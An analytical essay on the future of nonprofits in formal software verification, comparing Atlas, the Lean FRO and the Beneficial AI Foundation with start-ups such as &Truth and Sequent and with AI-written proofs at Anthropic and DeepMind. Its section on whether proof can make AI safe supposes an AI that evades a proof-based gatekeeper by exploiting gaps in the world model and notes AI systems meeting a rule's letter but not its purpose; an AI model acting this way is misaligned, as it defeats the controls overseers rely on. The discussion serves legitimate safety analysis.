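A nonprofit that has finished its work, or passed it to a better-suited organisation, has no reason to stay open. Atlas took this view from the start, since it planned to turn successful projects into separate organisations. The Lean FRO was also meant to be temporary, and its *Mission* (2023) announced a five-year plan to make the Lean proof assistant self-sustaining. On this view, a short runway is not a great worry, because money and people will move to wherever they are most useful.

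Specialists from these groups have mostly kept working in the field. Gross went on to Theorem Labs, and Atlas's work on AI chips continued at Earendil. After ARIA's theory projects at GLAIVE and ALTER closed, Master and Kosoy carried on their research at Coherence Research and CORAL. But these four cases are easy to find because the people involved kept publishing and applying for grants. Someone who left the field when a project closed would have left no such record.

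There is much less evidence that code survives in the same way. Atlas's Specification IDE has no known users. Miyazono may have applied some of what he learned from it to the larger project he later designed, but that project is a fresh start. The clearest example of a method in use elsewhere is the sampling technique from Master's team, which is now part of the modelling tool Petrinaut. However, that team is still there to fix it, so the example offers little evidence of what happens after a group closes.

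When a group closes, its researchers take their knowledge to their next jobs, but someone still has to maintain its code. An open licence lets anyone take over a verified library, but no one has to, and a Lean proof can stop compiling when the libraries it uses change. Finding a new maintainer and explaining the design to them takes time, and a group with two months' money will probably spend that time looking for a grant. To close in an orderly way, a group therefore needs a separate reserve, which general support can pay for but a grant for a single tool often can't.

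The Lean FRO's first five years end in July 2028, but it may not close then. In October 2025, *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) still described its goals as ones for "the next five years", which could mean a later end date or just be old wording. Losing Lean's full-time developers would affect most of the groups that verify software, so it matters a good deal to them whether users and companies are ready to pay for its upkeep by July 2028.

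## What is left for nonprofits once companies and general AI models can verify software?

Companies have begun to hire the people the nonprofits depend on. Ullrich, one of the architects of Lean, announced on 29 October 2026 that he had joined the start-up &Truth as "Chief Lean Officer" (Ullrich, 2026). He kept his position at the Lean FRO and added that &Truth was hiring.

### The new companies

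&Truth came out of secrecy that day with $70m in seed funding from investors it did not name, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. That is about 34 times what Atlas Computing had raised by April 2026. &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Two of its three founders are academics. Clark Barrett of Stanford sits on the steering committee of CSLib, the shared Lean library for computer science. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified Move's borrow checker in 27 days. The third founder, Chris Hsu, comes from finance.

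One of &Truth's projects is a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into formal specifications. Atlas had $300,000 and ten months to build a similar tool. &Truth estimates that AI and its own automation will together make proofs 10,000 times faster, but it had no product or customer at its launch, so the estimate is still unproven.

Sequent, a much smaller London start-up, raised $2.2m in November 2026, slightly more than Atlas's recorded income over two years. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) traces the company to a flaw that its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced in 2021 into the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60m from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety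 researcher at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove the compiler correct, and the two founded Sequent. Engineers give its product a rule in plain language, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance. An AI then looks for a proof, which the proof assistant HOL4 checks. Curve is the first paying customer.

Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, was one of the two lead investors in Sequent, so Tallinn backs both companies and nonprofits. Unlike money he gives to Atlas, money he invests in Sequent may come back with a profit, which he could then give away. A nonprofit that asks him to fund a tool therefore needs a good explanation of why investors wouldn't fund it.

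Other companies are targeting customers for whom errors could have serious consequences. Pramaana Labs raised $27m to check AI models' answers in tax, medical diagnosis and other regulated work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Logos Research, which came out of Imperial College London, is aiming at algorithmic trading, according to Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*. Harmonic extended its proof system to C programs and chip designs in October, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026).

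### What AI can now prove

Atlas hired Jason Gross for its specification tool, but he left to start Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Gross co-authored, describes how Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is one of the largest verification results so far.

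Claude's proofs started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Instead of sampling inputs, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Fuzzing could never cover all of these inputs, because there are roughly 2⁵¹²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of tests as 239. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

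The theorem doesn't require the output to be right, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. But "doesn't crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, so nobody had to work out a new specification for each library, which is probably a large part of why the method scaled. The proofs also assume a Linux machine with a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are harder to model but much more common. Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 used AI models with expert guidance to produce a proof for a whole Linux process on x86.

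Messaging software needs a much more particular specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the code that implements the Signal protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that a person has to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a model of the processor's instructions. The proving agents worked autonomously, while a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

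This result directly affects the Beneficial AI Foundation, whose Signal Shot project set out to verify the Signal protocol and its code, and later to connect the two. DeepMind connected them about seven months after the project launched. Signal Shot still has work to do, because DeepMind's proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging and not the entire library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). But a small nonprofit and its volunteers can't expect to write proofs faster than DeepMind.

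DeepMind built a specialised system for this, but engineers can also get useful results with a general model and little else. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections.

### The case against building tools

If general models can find proofs, a nonprofit has little reason to build a specialised proof-writer. ARIA gave much the same reason in 2025 when it cancelled its £18m award. The same reasoning now applies to the software around the models, because companies are building it with far more money and some release it free. DeepMind's published work, for example, includes a Lean model of 64-bit Arm machine code, while Alexandre Rademaker of Atlas had been building a processor model for his port of Amazon's s2n-bignum library.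 If a group of three spends a year on a tool, a new model or a free release may make it unnecessary before they finish.

This argument is strong for writing code and proofs. It is weaker for writing specifications, and it hardly applies to checking that a specification expresses what people want. It doesn't apply at all to the proof assistant, the program that checks the proofs, because people rely on it more as AI writes more proofs.

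In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect evidence that specifications are now the harder part of verification. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their examples are easy to check. In one, researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step of algebra, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The translator wrote a formal version in which *x* had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

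In another case, researchers asked Claude to specify how etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, makes the copies agree. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying algorithm. The specification passed every check but barely reflected etcd's code. Leading models' specifications of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Newer models will probably agree with the code more often, because testers can measure that. Progress may be slower on matching what people want, which is harder to measure.

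### Choosing specifications and sharing definitions

Nonprofits could therefore concentrate on deciding what software should have to do. For one type of Curve pool, for example, Sequent's tool has proved a limit on how much depositors can lose to any user through any sequence of actions, but somebody had to choose that limit, and a depositor might have preferred a lower one. A company can make such decisions well for a product it alone owns. They are harder when many organisations use the same software and none of them represents the people it affects, such as patients whose records pass between hospitals.

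Governments are the natural authority in such cases. They already publish the cryptographic standards that verifiers translate into Lean, and they can make a specification compulsory, which no nonprofit can do. They also have access to the people who run the systems. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann offers ARIA's cybersecurity teams introductions to operators of critical infrastructure, who can help them get their specifications right. A university could also write a good specification, but would have less reason to revise it every year.

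A nonprofit can draft a specification before any government knows it needs one, and can ask the affected people what they want. This work is useful, but companies can do it too. ARIA chose a company, HASH, to lead work on how people and AI agents write and audit specifications.

Shared libraries are an even less secure reason for a nonprofit to exist. &Truth is building on CSLib and plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source. If it does, the public will get definitions that donors would otherwise have had to fund. But a company can lose interest in a library or steer it towards its own products. An independent committee that decides what enters the library protects against such steering, and costs much less than employing the people who write the code.

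The Lean FRO already mixes nonprofit and commercial interests. Its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, is also a vice president at Amazon's cloud division (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Such double roles bring companies' money and experience into a nonprofit project, but two of Lean's most important developers now also work for companies with their own commercial interests.

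### Checking claims that software is "verified"

Many vendors will soon call their software "verified," and most buyers won't be able to judge what that means. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the program and the verified properties instead of using the phrase "formally verified software." He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of such software by a thousand. Readers used to trust a project like seL4 partly because it had received years of work and peer review, and few of the new projects will get that attention.

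The kernel checks the proof, but a reviewer has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the tools. A small group could do this. Reading DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines at 100 lines an hour would take one person 260 hours, or about seven working weeks. The group could also run the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and look for differences. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this test, which can't prove that the two agree but finds some mistakes with little effort.

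Companies already sell audits, but the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Academics don't have that incentive, and Sosso and colleagues' audit of the CLEVER benchmark was excellent. However, checking the same product again after each release would give a researcher little to publish. ARIA pays an independent red team to attack its grantees' software, which is a good model, but it covers only ARIA's own projects.

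Independent checking is the best remaining case for a specialised nonprofit, because a few people can do the work and its value depends on the checkers having nothing to sell. The Beneficial AI Foundation's VeriLib, which maps the gaps in a project's proofs, is a start. Funding is a problem here too, because Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and now backs Sequent. A nonprofit that relied mainly on his donations would have its own conflict of interest when checking those companies' proofs, so it would need other donors or a strict rule about which claims it examined.

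### Work without customers

Most open-source libraries have no one to pay for their verification. Charities could fund this work, but companies may do some of it themselves. Anthropic and DeepMind verified open-source code without a paying customer, presumably in part to show what their models could do, and companies may well keep doing this for famous projects.

Keeping proofs up to date is less attractive to companies than writing them. Whenever the code changes, someone has to repair the proof and check whether the specification still fits. Curve can pay Sequent for this work, but a library with two volunteer maintainers can't, and a company gains little publicity from repeated updates. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the result. A nonprofit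 could take on a few of these programs and maintain their proofs for years.

Governments have the strongest reason to pay, since everyone benefits from secure infrastructure. *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for verification to become a national mission. Public money wouldn't necessarily go to nonprofits, though. ARIA's cybersecurity call, for example, was open to companies and universities on the same terms as nonprofits.

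Nonprofits can still bring people together, but this is relatively cheap and easy for others to copy. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company with long experience of formal methods, proposes that the company help unite the field and build benchmarks for AI-written proofs. Universities regularly run conferences. Competitors may speak more freely at a meeting that none of them runs, so Atlas's FMxAI events could stay useful, but one or two meetings a year can't justify a large organisation.

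### Can proof make AI itself safe?

Faster proofs help less with the original goal of guaranteeing that an AI system acting in the world does no harm. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such guarantees cannot be achieved for the threats people fear most. Proofs deal with symbols and rules, but biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules to reason from. Even if they did, a prover would need precise measurements of the starting conditions.

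If a small error in describing a system doubles every two days, making the first measurement a thousand times more precise would extend a reliable forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. For such a system, no realistic improvement in measurement would support a guarantee that lasts for years.

Supporters can answer that short-term predictions are enough. A gatekeeper could approve an action for the next hour, measure again, and hand control to a safe backup if it can't find a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the world model, so the guarantee becomes a bound on the probability of harm. This approach works well for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and can reverse most decisions, but it is much less convincing for the release of an organism, which nobody can undo.

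A second answer is that all engineering rests on assumptions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon points out that a proof about a program usually assumes a correct processor, and that a proof about the processor would still assume some physics. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the HACMS programme and was then about to become ARIA's chief executive, compares today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. She wants people to close and lock them, but doesn't think total security is a sensible goal.

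That is a better defence of verified software than of relying on a proof to control an AI that may be more capable than its makers. An AI pursuing a forbidden result may search for exactly the case in which the world model is wrong, which a bridge can't do. The proof would still be valid within the model, but the harm would happen outside it. The AI could therefore get around the proof without proving a falsehood, which Tegmark and Omohundro rightly said no intelligence can do.

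Harm is also difficult to define. An AI financial assistant could obey the rule that no user may withdraw more than their balance and still persuade a pensioner to send her savings to a fraudster. Further rules might forbid payments to known fraudsters or limit the size of payments to strangers, but the limit would also block a deposit on a house. At DeepMind, Kumar studied how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule but miss its purpose.

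In Cook's approach, the owner of a system lists particular things that must never happen, such as storing unencrypted data, and leaves everything else unspecified. This avoids the need for a general definition of safety. Each item is worth having, and the list can grow after every accident. But the list can't establish that an AI is safe in general, because the next harm may not be on it. The approach may be good enough for accidents that people can survive and learn from, but it is inadequate for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

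Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help verification much before the dangerous systems arrived. He looks wrong about software, given how quickly AI has learned to write proofs. His doubt has held up better for the physical world, because a better prover doesn't supply the biological knowledge or measurements we lack.

Both objections also apply to verified software, but less strongly. A model of a processor can be wrong, but people designed the processor, wrote a manual for it and can test the model against the chip, whereas nobody has a manual for a cell. It is easy to say what a compression library should do but much harder to say what makes a user interface correct, so proof works best for the software furthest from human users. Keles compares the database to a car's engine and the interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula.

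Proofs about software also don't change the AI's character. If engineers verified every line of the program that runs a language model, they would know that it computes exactly what the model's trained weights determine, including any harmful advice. The proof would still help stop an intruder from stealing the weights and could help contain a misbehaving model, so verified software remains a useful layer of defence even if Dickson is right about the larger ambition.

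### Choosing an organisational form

A founder who wants to work on verification now has at least four realistic options.

| Form | Usual money | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small nonprofit | Gifts, grants, some contracts | Checking claims, neglected specifications, upkeep of public code | Uncertain income; can't offer shares to staff |
| Public benefit company | Investors, then customers | Tools that engineers will pay for | Investors expect a return |
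| Focused research organisation | Large gifts for a fixed term | One shared technical system, such as a proof assistant | Needs a new source of money when the term ends |
| University group | Research grants | New theory and training | Little reward for upkeep; students leave |

If a tool has willing buyers, a company is usually a better choice than a nonprofit. It can raise more, pay more and learn from customers whether the tool works, something Atlas never found out about its Specification IDE. The public benefit form gives the founders' purpose some protection, since directors may weigh it against profit. But investors will still press for profit, and &Truth will face the usual choice between giving its best work away and selling it.

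A focused research organisation makes sense when a project is too large for a few people and its result is too public to sell. Lean is a good example. Evan Miyazono was planning to use the same model to build tools that validate specifications, but the case for doing so became weaker when &Truth announced its specification factory. He would now need to show that a public tool would serve people the company won't, or that users shouldn't have to trust a vendor's judgement of its own specifications.

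Universities remain the best place to study questions with no foreseeable product, such as how to reason about a world model that may be wrong. Founders also come from universities (Barrett and Sergey are professors, and Logos came out of one), so a strong academic group may lose its best people to companies, just as a nonprofit does.

A founder's initial choice between a charity and a company is hard to undo. A US charity can't simply give its assets to a company that its founder owns, and a company can't easily become a charity once investors hold shares in it. A founder who is unsure whether anyone will pay for a tool could use a small grant to find out before incorporating, if a fiscal host will take on the project. If customers appear, investors can fund the tool, leaving scarce charitable money for work that has no buyer.
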